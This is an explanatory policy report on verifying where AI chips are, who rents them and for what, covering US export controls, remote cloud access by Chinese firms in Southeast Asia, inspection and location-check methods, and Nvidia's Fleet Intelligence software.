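# Verifying who uses AI compute, and for what, in cloud and sovereign data centers

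## Who owns, runs and uses AI compute

AI compute is the processing power used to train and run artificial intelligence models. Most of it is in data centers, on specialized chips that only a few companies design. The United States restricts exports of the most advanced of these chips, and researchers and diplomats have proposed broader AI rules based on these chips. All such rules need verification, which means an outsider must have some way to establish where the chips are, who uses them, and for what. Governments have focused mostly on where the chips are, but a company can use a chip in another country over a network without ever owning or possessing it.

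INF Tech, a Shanghai startup that develops AI for finance and health, arranged to rent chips in Jakarta that Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, could not legally have shipped to Shanghai. The *Wall Street Journal* traced the deal, and Tom's Hardware summarized it in *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*. Nvidia sold processors of its Blackwell generation to Aivres, a server maker. After finding INF Tech as a customer to rent the servers, Aivres sold 32 racks of them to the Indonesian telecommunications company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison for about $100 million. Each rack held 72 chips, for a total of 2,304. As of October 2025, the servers were being installed at Indosat's site in Jakarta. Lawyers called the arrangement legal because no chip went to China and neither Indosat nor INF Tech was on the Entity List, the US government's trade blacklist.

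The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, estimated in October 2026 that remote access to foreign data centers would supply about 24% of China's computing capacity by the end of 2026 and 31% by the end of 2027. It placed three quarters of those data centers in Southeast Asia. iG's *Como empresas de IA da China contornam sanções para obter chips* (2026) reports that the institute called the amount hard to measure and said cloud providers rarely disclose who their customers are or how much capacity each one uses.

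### Chips, clusters and two ways of counting

An accelerator, such as Nvidia's H100, is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI, which is mostly multiplying and adding very large tables of numbers. People in the industry also call accelerators GPUs (graphics processing units), because the design grew out of graphics cards. One multiplication or addition of two numbers is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and an H100 can do at most about 989.5 trillion of them per second on 16-bit numbers.

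A single chip is far too slow to train a large model. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set 10^26 operations as the threshold at which American cloud providers would have had to report a foreign customer's training run (Heim and Egan, *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, 2023). One H100 at full speed would need about 3,200 years to perform that many operations, while 25,000 of them running at 40% of their peak speed, an assumed but realistic rate, would need about four months. Developers therefore split a training run over thousands of chips, which need very fast links because each chip must receive the others' partial results before it can continue. A group of chips connected this way is called a cluster. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* reports that the computing used for the largest training runs has doubled roughly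 every six months over a decade, and argues that clusters of this size are easier to monitor than data or algorithms.

The H100's capacity of 989.5 trillion operations per second is a rate. The 10^26 operations are an amount of work, which is the rate multiplied by time. A thousand chips busy for thirty days do as much work as thirty thousand equally busy chips do in one day, so limiting one quantity does not limit the other. A tenant with a small cluster can reach a large total by running it for long enough, and a company can have an enormous cluster that sits idle.

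US export rules measure capacity, in a unit called total processing performance (TPP): a chip's peak operations per second, in trillions, times the bit length of the numbers. For the H100 that gives

989.5 × 16 = 15,832.

Multiplying by the bit length keeps the score from depending on the number format. An H100 does about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, around 1,979 trillion, and 1,979 × 8 is the same 15,832. In 2025, a score of 4,800 was enough by itself to bring a chip under the controls, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025). BIS is the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department agency that administers export controls.

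Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP scores of all the advanced chips in a group. BIS used this measure in its November 2026 rule on remote access, which sets a limit of 12 million. That equals about 758 H100s or, as VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* estimates, about 330 newer chips. A chip count is therefore a poor measure of capacity unless the chip model is also known.

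### The parties between a chip and its use

INF Tech's arrangement is a form of infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the renting of raw computing capacity over a network. Indosat is the operator, the company that runs the machines and can see their control systems. INF Tech is the tenant, the customer that rents the capacity. There can be more parties on either side of the operator and tenant, and each party normally sees only part of the chain.

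| Party | What it does | What it can normally see |
|---|---|---|
| Designer | Designs the accelerator and sells it, mostly to other firms in the trade | Its own buyers and the chips' serial numbers |
| Server maker | Builds chips into servers and racks | Its own buyer, the configuration, the delivery address |
| Distributor or reseller | Passes the hardware on, sometimes through several hands | The next buyer |
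| Chip owner | Pays for the machines and holds title to them | Where they stand, and the contract with whoever runs them |
| Data center landlord | Supplies the building, power and cooling | Who leases the space, total power draw, who comes through the door |
| Operator | Runs the machines and allots them to customers | Each account's chips and hours, power, network traffic; seldom code or data |
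| Cloud reseller | Rents capacity and sells it on under its own name | Its own customers and their bills |
| Tenant | Runs jobs on the chips | Its own code, data and purpose |
| Tenant's customers | Use the tenant's model or service | The service; rarely which chips run it, or where |

The sales end of this chain is already hard to follow. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a handful of large distributors, such as TD Synnex and Ingram Micro, that sell mostly through resellers, many of them small firms scattered around the world. A server may be sold four times between its designer and the data center.

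Heim and Egan told BIS in December 2023 that rented access to chips was a better point of control than chip sales. A seller can choose a chip's destination and first buyer but can't restrict its use afterward. (Nvidia has since begun developing software that estimates where its chips are.) A cloud provider already meters each customer's usage for billing and can cut the customer off at any time. Heim and Egan opposed a blanket ban because it might push customers toward providers in less regulated countries. Their argument holds for the American providers they had in mind. An operator in Jakarta or Johor can monitor its tenants in the same way, but it answers to a different government and depends on their rent.

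One company often holds several of the roles. Indosat bought the machines and also runs them. Aolani Cloud, founded in Singapore, owns and operates chips in Malaysia but rents data center space for them. Aolani (2026) announced non-binding letters of intent for 500 megawatts of space for its own equipment. The difference between landlord and operator matters when a government gives orders. The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026) reports that after the United States blacklisted the Singapore company Megaspeed and six related firms in November 2026, Malaysia's trade ministry had data centers told not to host the seven companies, lease them space or provide them with services. The bans on hosting and leasing apply even to a landlord that has no role in operating the machines.

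Knowing who legally owns a cluster also doesn't always reveal who uses it. Aolani has leased H100 servers to ByteDance, the Chinese parent of TikTok, since February 2025. In March 2026 Reuters, citing the *Journal*, reported a plan for ByteDance to use about 500 Blackwell systems in Malaysia, roughly 36,000 chips costing more than $2.5 billion. Aolani would own and run them, but it had only about $100 million worth of hardware at the time, and Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator* said it was unclear who was paying for the rest. Aolani said its customers do not own the chips and have no claims over them, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*. That may well be accurate, but a customer that rents nearly all of an operator's hardware can still decide what the machines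 do for years at a time.

An intermediary can keep the user's name out of the operator's records. The *Financial Times*, quoted in Wccftech's *China Tencent Gains Access to NVIDIA Blackwell AI Chips*, reported that Datasection, which runs Nvidia chips mainly in Japan and Australia, had won contracts worth more than $1.2 billion from one large customer for much of its stock of 15,000 Blackwell processors. People familiar with the deal identified the customer as the Chinese internet company Tencent, which dealt with Datasection through a third party. An inspector who read only the contracts might find only the third party. Tenants also have their own customers. ByteDance wanted the Malaysian chips partly to meet demand for AI from its customers around the world, so the people whose requests the chips process may be several contracts away from anyone who could check them.

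### Where, who and what for

Avellar and Grunewald sort verification methods by what they establish. End-location verification establishes whether chips are still where their export licence allows them to be. End-user verification establishes who acquires the chips or gets access to their computing power, and whether that party is legitimate. End-use verification establishes whether anyone is using the computing power for a prohibited purpose. The two authors also classify checks on how much computing a provider supplies to a customer as end-use verification. This is a slightly loose use of the term, since a quantity of FLOP does not reveal a purpose, but the quantity is often all an operator can report about a tenant's work.

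In the Jakarta deal, location is the easiest of the three to verify. An inspector with a list of serial numbers could confirm in a day or two that the racks are there. Who counts as the user depends on how far down the contracts one reads. The buyer is Indonesian and the tenant, INF Tech, is from Shanghai. Fudan University, where INF Tech's founder heads the AI institute, reportedly had representatives at the negotiations. As to use, the public has INF Tech's own statement that it does no research with military applications. Avellar and Grunewald rated ten methods and gave three of the location checks "high" for effectiveness, but no user or use check above "medium". These ratings are judgments, not test results, but it would be surprising if tests reversed the order.

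States want to know who uses AI compute, and for what, for several reasons, of which only export control has the force of law today. An export control requires a seller to get a government licence before sending certain goods, software or technology abroad. The United States introduced its controls on advanced chips for China in October 2022 to preserve its lead in AI. Since January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security has reviewed applications to sell certain chips to China case by case, where it used to presume refusal, according to its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). A government may also want warning of very large training runs, whoever conducts them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a scheme in which a developer notifies its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the compute provider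 confirms the notification before opening a large cluster. Rival states might one day agree to limit or disclose such training, and would then need to check on each other. The board considers compute well suited to these checks because chips are physical and countable and one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones. It also warns that developers can avoid checks based on tracing hardware by renting capacity in another jurisdiction.

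Some dangers are hard to prevent by overseeing compute. Avellar and Grunewald point out that developing weapons of mass destruction may not take an exceptional amount of computing, so a determined group could find enough at home or through smuggling. Verification of large tenants would miss such a group.

### Two senses of sovereign AI

States own or back some AI data centers. Governments and vendors call this sovereign AI, a term that covers two different things.

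In the first sense, the term means national computing capacity that a state owns or sponsors but builds with foreign chips. Indonesia is an example. Gomes, in *Indonesia Tech Leaders Team With NVIDIA and Partners to Launch Nation’s AI*, presents the country's programme as bringing sovereign AI to more than 277 million Indonesians. NVIDIA's *Indonesia on Track to Achieve Sovereign AI Goals* describes a national AI center that Indosat, Nvidia, the American network company Cisco and the communications ministry are setting up with Blackwell chips. Both pages are Nvidia publicity. Indosat is therefore a partner of the state and also rents capacity to INF Tech, a Shanghai startup, though this doesn't show that INF Tech's racks are part of the national programme. Aolani, ByteDance's supplier in Malaysia, is also exploring capacity for Malaysian sovereign AI programmes. A foreign government keeps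 some leverage over this kind of sovereign capacity, because the next shipment of chips may need its licence.

The second sense is computing that a state shields from foreign access, under its own law and as far as possible on its own hardware. China has gone furthest in this. RCR Wireless' *Tencent Cloud expands support for Chinese AI chips* relays reports that the authorities discouraged companies from using Nvidia's H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, particularly in government and security-related projects. The authorities are also reportedly requiring data centers to adopt more domestic chips. When a data center runs on domestic chips, a foreign verifier has no export licence to withhold and no supplier's sales records to consult.

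## What counting and locating chips can show

A verifier who wants to know where American chips went can start with sales and export records. Avellar and Grunewald describe six ways of checking. They rate each method's effectiveness, based on judgment, by how reliably it would expose three kinds of adversary: a well-funded entity linked to a state, a company that buys through shell firms, and a broker that exists to resell chips to forbidden destinations. "High" means all three would find the method hard to evade. "Medium" means a sophisticated actor has ways around it, and "low" means a moderately resourced one could defeat it alone.

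| Method | What the checker needs | What the checker learns | Main cost | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export documents | Licences, invoices, shipping papers | Where the papers place a sample of chips | Reading time, much of it open to automation | Low |
| On-site inspection | Serial numbers, a rack map, entry to the building | Whether the listed chips are there that day | Inspectors and travel | High |
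| Fixed cameras | Secure cameras, serial numbers | Whether the racks stay in place | Installation and monitoring | Medium |
| Directed video walkthrough | A live feed, an employee to carry the camera | Whether the racks are there during the call | Auditors' and employees' time | Medium |
| Random return requests | A register of chips and owners | Whether particular chips can reach a US office within a day or two | Secure storage and trained staff abroad | High |
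| Signal delay | A secret key in each chip, servers at known places | The greatest distance at which a chip can be | New firmware and a server network | High |

### Documents and serial numbers

To check export documents, an auditor picks a random sample of chips and traces each one on paper from the factory to the data center. The auditor checks whether the export licence, purchase order, invoice and buyer's statement of end use agree on the parties, quantities and destinations. The carrier's tracking data, the bill of lading (the shipping document that lists the goods and the parties) and the warehouse's receiving log should show the same goods arriving at the licensed address.

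Forged documents can defeat this check, and sales become hard to trace once a reseller is involved. Under US rules, Nvidia and the server makers are not liable for what happens to the chips after a resale unless they had "knowledge" that the reseller meant to divert them. They must investigate warning signs and may not deliberately avoid learning of them. A foreign reseller is liable under the same rules, but an American auditor would need access to its books, and often help from the reseller's government. Avellar and Grunewald therefore see document checks mainly as a way to confirm that American companies and their foreign subsidiaries aren't selling directly to forbidden buyers.

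No central list shows which chips exist and who holds them now. BIS has quantities and end users from licence applications and export filings, but these records cover past shipments, not what is in any building today. Its general recordkeeping rules don't require inventory logs, though Data Center Validated End Users, which are data centers that BIS has approved in advance, must keep them and report twice a year. Avellar and Grunewald propose a central register of serial numbers and owners. Ideally it would include chips that foreign firms re-export, though some governments might not cooperate. Without a register, an inspector can still notice that a building is far too small for the number of chips supposedly sent there, but can't tell whether a particular chip is missing.

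### Inspections in person and by camera

Before an on-site inspection, the data center sends the inspector its export licence, serial numbers, rack map, arrival logs and the names of the employees who will act as guides. At the site, the inspector checks the serial numbers on a random sample of chips against the list, takes photographs stamped with time and place, and reports any discrepancy. This gives good evidence, but only about one building on one day. Inspections also take a lot of labor, and BIS is a small agency. The Trump administration requested $450 million for it for fiscal year 2027. Avellar and Grunewald would reserve inspections for high-risk exports.

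Smugglers have reportedly prepared for inspections. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, describes one reported case. A smuggler used a Malaysian shell company to buy 2,400 chips through a reseller, put them in a data center in Malaysia for inspectors to see, and later sent them to China. An inspector who visited before the chips were moved would have found nothing wrong.

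In 2026, US prosecutors indicted three men affiliated with Super Micro, an American server maker, on charges of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. One was an executive and another a senior employee. According to Avellar and Grunewald's summary of the indictment, the scheme involved showing inspectors non-working replicas, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, of servers that had already gone to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the data center's local law firm. An indictment is only an accusation, but inspectors have to guard against this method whether or not it was used here.

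Some defenses are simple. Inspectors can compare their guides' credentials with the names they received beforehand, look for signs that someone has replaced a label, and check that the machines run. A stronger test is to have a powered-on chip prove its identity with the secret key inside it, since a key is much harder to copy than a label. None of these checks would have exposed the Malaysian shell company while its chips were still in the racks, though repeated unannounced visits might have.

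Inspecting a data center by video costs less than traveling to it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already monitors nuclear material with cameras in containers that reveal tampering. For chips, each fixed camera would sign its footage with a credential stored in its hardware and would be in view of another camera. In a walkthrough, a data center employee carries the camera while the auditor gives instructions, such as to open a certain rack or show a code the auditor has just made up. Unexpected instructions help because software can now generate false video in real time, which might replace the live feed. Avellar and Grunewald also suggest placing laser scanners around the racks, which nuclear inspectors also use, so that a forger would have to fool several instruments at once.

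Cameras and visits at declared sites also give no information about chips in undeclared buildings. The IAEA discovered the same kind of weakness in Iraq, when its early safeguards, which relied heavily on inspecting facilities, failed to detect the country's secret weapons program in the late 1980s.

### Random return requests

With a register, BIS could choose serial numbers at random and tell the owners to ship those chips to the nearest US embassy, consulate or commercial office within 24 to 48 hours. Staff there would check the chips and return them. An owner whose chip was in Shanghai would have to get it back across a border before the deadline. No one uses this method for export controls yet.

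The burden on owners looks small. A study of 1,056 A100 and H100 chips at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications found that about 0.45% needed physical replacement each year, so data centers already have routines for swapping chips. Those chips were in older servers, though, and a rack of 72 Blackwell chips may be harder to take apart. BIS could also lend owners a spare while it holds the original. The embassies would have more to do, because they would need secure storage and people who can recognize a replica, or a genuine chip carrying another chip's serial number. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

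A fairly small random sample is enough to expose large losses. Suppose that 5% of an owner's chips are missing and that the owner can't get any of them back in time. Each random request then has a 95% chance of landing on a chip that is still there. The chance that sixty requests all do so is 0.95^60, or about 4.6%, so the chance of catching at least one missing chip is

1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 0.954,

or about 95%. The total number of chips hardly matters: sixty requests work about as well for 100,000 chips as for 2,000. The share that is missing matters a great deal. If only 1% of the chips are gone, sixty requests catch a missing one about 45% of the time, and BIS would need about 300 requests to get back to 95%.

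Now take a data center as large as the one in Jakarta, with all 2,304 chips in their racks, and suppose that the operator rents every one of them to a user whom the rules forbid. No chip is missing, so the chance that a request exposes one is

1 − 1^60 = 0.

BIS could request all 2,304 chips, and the operator would deliver each one on time with the right serial number, just as an operator with only lawful customers would.

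### Timing a chip's reply

The signal-delay check does not require anyone to visit the data center or move a chip. It relies on a secret key that is unique to each advanced chip. It also needs landmark servers, which are computers that the verifier trusts and whose locations the verifier knows. The check has four steps:

1. The landmark server sends the chip a new random number, called a challenge, and starts a clock.
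2. The chip signs the number with its secret key.
3. The chip sends the signature back.
4. The server stops the clock and checks the signature.

A valid signature shows that the reply came from that chip or something else that holds its key, so a computer near the landmark server can't answer in the chip's place without the key. Because the number is new, nobody could have recorded the right reply earlier.

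The clock then gives a limit on distance. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond, and the message has to travel both ways, so

maximum distance = 200 km per ms × round-trip time ÷ 2.

A round trip of 1 ms puts the chip within 100 km of the server. The chip is usually closer than that limit, because cables take detours and network equipment adds delay. Each millisecond the chip spends on its signature also adds 100 km to the limit, unless the verifier knows how long signing takes and can subtract it.

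Even a large circle can rule out some countries. For example, a chip in Jakarta is about 900 km from Singapore, so a signal sent over fibre from a server in Singapore needs at least 9 ms to get there and back. If the reply takes 15 ms, the chip is within 1,500 km of Singapore and can't be in mainland China. A reply from a chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 km away, would take at least 38 ms.

Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million for developing the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the server network. By comparison, Indosat's 32 racks alone cost about $100 million. A rudimentary prototype already exists for the H100.

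An owner can make a chip look farther away or closer than it is. Slowing the replies, for instance by sending them on a long detour, makes the circle too wide to be useful. That is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove that the chip has moved. An owner can also make a distant chip look closer by leasing dark fibre, which is spare cable that carries no one else's traffic. This works if the verifier judges distance from the usual delays on the internet, but not if the verifier's limit already assumes the fastest possible fibre route. Radio signals travel faster still, at nearly 300 km per millisecond, so a very cautious verifier would allow 150 km for each millisecond of round trip. Someone who takes control of a landmark server can falsify the measurements.

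I would expect a government to target the chip's key, because anyone who extracts it can use a small computer in Malaysia to respond in place of a chip in Shanghai.

CNAS warns that such commercial security features are not usually designed to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) likewise treats protection against physical tampering as an open research problem. The "high" rating therefore seems generous where the adversary is a state, though it may well be right for a broker. The check also can't reach a chip that is crated or switched off, so it misses diversion between export and installation.

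The check doesn't reveal a chip's precise location or anything about how the chip is being used, which CNAS considers an advantage. This makes the check easier for owners to accept, but it also means that a chip in Jakarta sends the same reply no matter who has rented it.

### The Chip Security Act

In the United States, the proposed Chip Security Act would legally require some of these methods. Lawmakers introduced the bill in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. By November the Senate had added it to its version of the annual defense bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that the last lawmaker whose approval it needed then agreed to keep it in the final text. As of early December 2026, Congress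 had not yet passed the defense bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

The act would direct the Commerce Department to require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced chips that go abroad. Chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they suspect that chips have reached prohibited users (Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen, *US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO*, 2026). The mechanism could be facility inspections or company attestations instead of a signal-delay check, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

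The choice among them matters. Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal experience, quotes the committee's text from March in a blog post, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. That text gives the department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement and accepts "periodic on-site audits or inventories" as a mechanism. Rehman objects that periodic inspections need not be random or come at short notice, so an owner could prepare for them. The Malaysian case supports this objection. People familiar with the negotiations told Eastland that the bill had changed little, but the department could still choose a stricter method than the text demands.

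The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and cosponsor of the bill, said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could do the tracking. Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm this.

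### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia's location software, Fleet Intelligence, relies on a small program, called an agent, that the customer installs on its own servers. According to Nvidia, the agent measures each chip's power draw, temperature, clock speed, utilization and memory, as well as the server's processor, disk and network use. It sends this data to Nvidia's cloud service, where the customer can view it by site and by machine.

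Location Business News' *Nvidia Introduces Opt-In Software to Track and Manage AI GPU Fleets* reports that Nvidia's software works out where GPUs are from network data and system settings, without GPS. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) adds that it also uses communication delay. On Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips, the software can also confirm cryptographically that the hardware is genuine and that nobody has altered its configuration. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), the software also runs on Hopper chips, such as the H100, but cannot make these checks there.

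The measurements go to the customer and to Nvidia. Nvidia describes the software as a tool customers can use to verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits, and its announcement does not mention a continuous feed to the government.

Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence as optional software in 2025 and made it generally available for free in May 2026. Southeast Asian companies must now use it to become official Nvidia cloud partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the software for all neoclouds (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. The announced requirement does not cover American providers or companies that run chips only for themselves.

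This is a supplier's condition, not a law. TecnoAndroid notes that Nvidia gave neither a starting date nor the exact method for verifying location in an audit. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* found no stated penalty for refusing. Nvidia says the software covers more than 100,000 chips, about as many as Tencent alone reportedly leases from the American company Oracle in Southeast Asia. The software's agent runs on machines the operator controls, and none of the measurements on Nvidia's list identifies a tenant.

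### Why the count still matters

Smuggling remains profitable enough to justify this effort. Tom's Hardware reports that a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips, which sells for about $600,000 internationally, fetched $2.8 million in China in October 2026. Lowyat.NET, in *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*, relays a Bloomberg report of Blackwell hardware in a Shanghai data center. The server maker Gigabyte confirmed that it had shipped the servers to a customer in Malaysia. An auditor with only the export papers might have traced them no further than that customer. Asking for a randomly chosen chip to be returned would probably have exposed the diversion. A signal-delay check might also have exposed it, if only because the chips had stopped replying.

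Checks on who uses the chips depend on the same chip count. Suppose an operator declares 10,000 chips and can show a lawful tenant and a plausible workload for each one. If it also has 2,000 unregistered chips, it can let a forbidden customer use those, and every record it gives an auditor about the other 10,000 will still be true.

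## How the user of a chip becomes separate from its location

Suppose a data center has 10,000 H100s in a country where US rules allow them. The operator rents out all of them, many through resellers. One reseller rents 700 chips to a company in Singapore, and another rents 700 to a company in Dubai. Both companies have the same ultimate parent, which is headquartered in China. Every chip still passes a location check because none has moved.

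The US rule of November 2026 on remote access sets its limit at 12 million TPP, and

700 × 15,832 ≈ 11.1 million,

so each rental on its own stays below it. Together the two tenants have 1,400 chips and about 22.2 million TPP, nearly twice the limit. Nobody has to forge a document for this to happen. The operator knows the two resellers, and each reseller knows its own customer. To notice the common parent, someone would need both resellers' customer lists and would have to trace each company to its owner.

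By the standards of the largest AI developers, 1,400 chips is not much. At 40% of peak speed, the chips would need almost six years to perform 10^26 operations. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) makes a similar point about INF Tech, whose roughly 2,300 Blackwell chips are enough to fine-tune a leading model (adjust it with further training) but far too few to train a new one. With 25,000 H100s, a run of 10^26 operations could finish in about four months, but the parent would need 36 rentals of 700 chips and would then have to make the 36 separate blocks work together.

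### Dividing a chip and a cluster

A serial number and a secret key identify a whole chip. An operator can divide the chip among several tenants, and any identifier for an individual share comes from software.

Nvidia's Multi-Instance GPU splits one chip into up to seven parts. Each part has its own share of the arithmetic units and memory, so a job in one part can't read the data of a job in another. The software that runs the chip gives each part an identifier, and an administrator can list the parts and see which are busy. The identifier only labels hardware, so a monitor needs the operator's record of who received each part to connect it to a tenant. A location check on an H100 gives the same result whether the chip serves one tenant or seven, because all the parts share the chip's key.

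A virtual GPU usually leaves a better record. The operator runs several virtual machines (software imitations of separate computers) on one server, and each appears to have its own GPU. The program that manages the virtual machines must track which one has which virtual GPU, and the operator's cloud software links each virtual machine to a customer account. A monitor who gets both records can trace the chip to an account, although the account may belong to a reseller.

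Time sharing leaves the least evidence of who used a chip. Several jobs take turns on the whole chip, often for a few milliseconds each, and the chip's power and utilization counters record only their combined total. To divide that total among tenants, an operator has to rely on the server operating system's list of running programs. If a reseller's software starts all the programs, they may all be listed under the reseller's name.

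Sharing chips makes commercial sense for operators because many would otherwise sit idle. The forum thread *Alibaba Cloud says it cut Nvidia AI GPU use by 82%* quotes a report on the Chinese company's marketplace for AI models, where Alibaba Cloud had set aside 17.7% of the GPUs for models that received only 1.35% of the requests. The saving in the title came from pooling GPUs among models.

When tenants share chips, the number of chips a tenant uses becomes a less clear measure of its computing power. A tenant that rents one seventh of each of 4,900 H100s gets roughly the computing power of 700 whole chips, yet it has jobs on nearly half the chips in the building. A company training a large model would not choose this arrangement, because parts of different chips lack the fast direct links that such training needs. Divided chips are better suited to small models and experiments. For the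 largest users, what matters is how whole servers are divided among tenants.

A program called a scheduler usually makes that division. It keeps a queue of jobs and assigns each one to free machines. When a job ends, another customer's job can start on the same chips within seconds or minutes, so an inspector who gets an accurate list of tenants on Monday can't assume it is still accurate on Tuesday.

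The scheduler's log is probably the most useful record in the data center, since it normally lists the account, machines, and start and end times for each job. But an administrator can alter it, and whoever creates an account decides how much its name reveals. The data center's operator may also not have the log. If a reseller leases 2,000 chips and runs its own scheduler on them, the operator's records show a single customer, and only the reseller can see that twenty tenants are using the chips.

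The parent company in the example can't simply treat its two blocks of 700 as one cluster. Operators normally keep different tenants' networks apart, so the blocks would have to exchange results over ordinary connections even if they were in the same room. That would badly slow most large training runs, but it matters much less for work that divides easily. For example, one block could train a model while the other tests earlier versions or produces training data, or both could answer users' requests.

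Regulators can respond to such splitting by lowering their thresholds, though this burdens other customers. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) reports the views of a working group at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. Several members said that if a user could split a sensitive job over about ten clusters, the monitoring threshold might have to be ten times lower than the size of job that regulators care about. Monitoring would then cover more researchers and startups doing harmless work, and their providers would need to log their activity in more detail. Other members thought the threshold could stay well above ordinary use, because typical research takes far less computing than frontier training.

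### Dividing by contract

A scheduler can give a chip to a new user in minutes, but a lease can determine who uses it for years. Tan reports that Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's new capacity in contracts of five to seven years. Such a customer may take a whole hall or building. Cloud companies also lease space this way. Verdict's *Oracle to establish cloud services centre in Indonesia* (2025) relays a Bloomberg report that Oracle, an American cloud provider, planned to lease entire plots on the Indonesian island of Batam from the landlord DayOne. Oracle did not confirm the plan. The plots could support at least 120 megawatts, enough for about 80,000 H100s if each needs 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment.

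DayOne is the international division of the Chinese data center company GDS. Its largest client was ByteDance, and its second largest was Oracle. As Oracle's landlord, DayOne has no particular reason to know which customers Oracle serves from the site. ByteDance could in principle be DayOne's tenant in one building and Oracle's customer in the next, so an auditor who checked only one company's contracts would miss the capacity ByteDance gets through the other.

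Many large tenants rent bare metal, meaning whole servers without the provider's software on them. They can install their own scheduler and divide the machines among subsidiaries or customers without telling the provider.

Resale and subletting lengthen the chain further. A reseller rents a large block at a discount and sells it on in smaller pieces, as both resellers in the example do. A tenant with more chips than it needs may sublet some. The operator can forbid subletting in the contract, but if a tenant does it anyway, the operator still gets the same rent and sees the same busy machines.

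Landlords can also reassign a data center's space and power to another company, sometimes before any chips arrive. Bridge Data Centres had set aside 68.4 megawatts in Malaysia for Megaspeed, the Singapore company that the United States later blacklisted. In February 2026, Bridge told lenders that the space would go to another cloud provider, Zenlayer, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Business Times' *No Malaysian probe yet into Nvidia customer Megaspeed’s unit*.

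A joint venture can give a foreign company access to chips without a rental contract. Suppose the company puts up 40% of the money for a local firm that buys chips, and the shareholders agree that the company may use 40% of them. It may never appear on a customer list or receive a monthly bill, so an auditor who asks the local firm for its cloud customers could get a complete and accurate answer that leaves out the foreign company.

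Before November 2026, US rules limited chip rentals much less than sales. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* notes that licences for Nvidia's H200 reportedly capped purchases at 75,000 chips per Chinese customer, while no such cap applied to renting, even for the newer Blackwell chips.

Nvidia has since tried a limit of its own. Infobae's *Oracle canceló un contrato de USD 7.000 millones con una firma china* (2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that Nvidia told its cloud customers to sell at least 51% of their capacity to companies that are not Chinese. The operator with 10,000 H100s would easily comply, since the two tenants with a Chinese parent have only 14% of its chips. It could rent another 3,500 chips to such tenants and still meet the limit. An operator also has to know who is behind each customer to calculate its percentage, and the operator in the example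 doesn't.

### What the operator can see

How much a provider can see of a customer's work depends on what the customer rents, which can range from an empty machine to answers from a model someone else has already trained.

| Level of access | What the customer controls | What the provider can normally see |
|---|---|---|
| Bare metal | The whole server, including its operating system | Which servers and for how long; power draw; the amount and destination of network traffic |
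| Virtual machine | An operating system inside the provider's software | All of that, plus the resources of each virtual machine; memory and files too, unless encryption protects them |
| Managed training | The code, data and settings it hands to the provider's service | The size, length and logs of each job, and often the code and data |
| Finished model | Its own questions and instructions | Each request and answer, and the account that sent it |

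A provider sees the least when it rents out bare-metal servers. The tenant runs the operating system, so it could remove a monitoring program such as the one Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence relies on. The provider would still run the network switches and have a separate controller on each server that reports power and temperature. From these it could tell that a tenant's 700 chips had been heavily used for three weeks, but not who had written the code.

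With virtual machines, the provider's software runs underneath the customer's, so the provider could read the customer's memory. Newer chips, including the H100, can encrypt that memory so that the provider can't read it. With managed training, the customer hands over its code and data and the provider runs the job, so the provider has a much better idea of the job's purpose.

Cloud companies generally say they do not monitor their customers' work, partly to protect privacy, but Tan notes that they have the technical means to monitor it.

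The data center's operator may also see less of how the chips are used than a tenant does. Suppose one of the two tenants puts its own model on its 700 chips and sells access to it over the internet. That tenant sees every question its customers ask, while the operator, which only rents it bare metal, sees encrypted traffic. A government that wanted a report on what the customers were doing would need to order it from the tenant rather than the operator.

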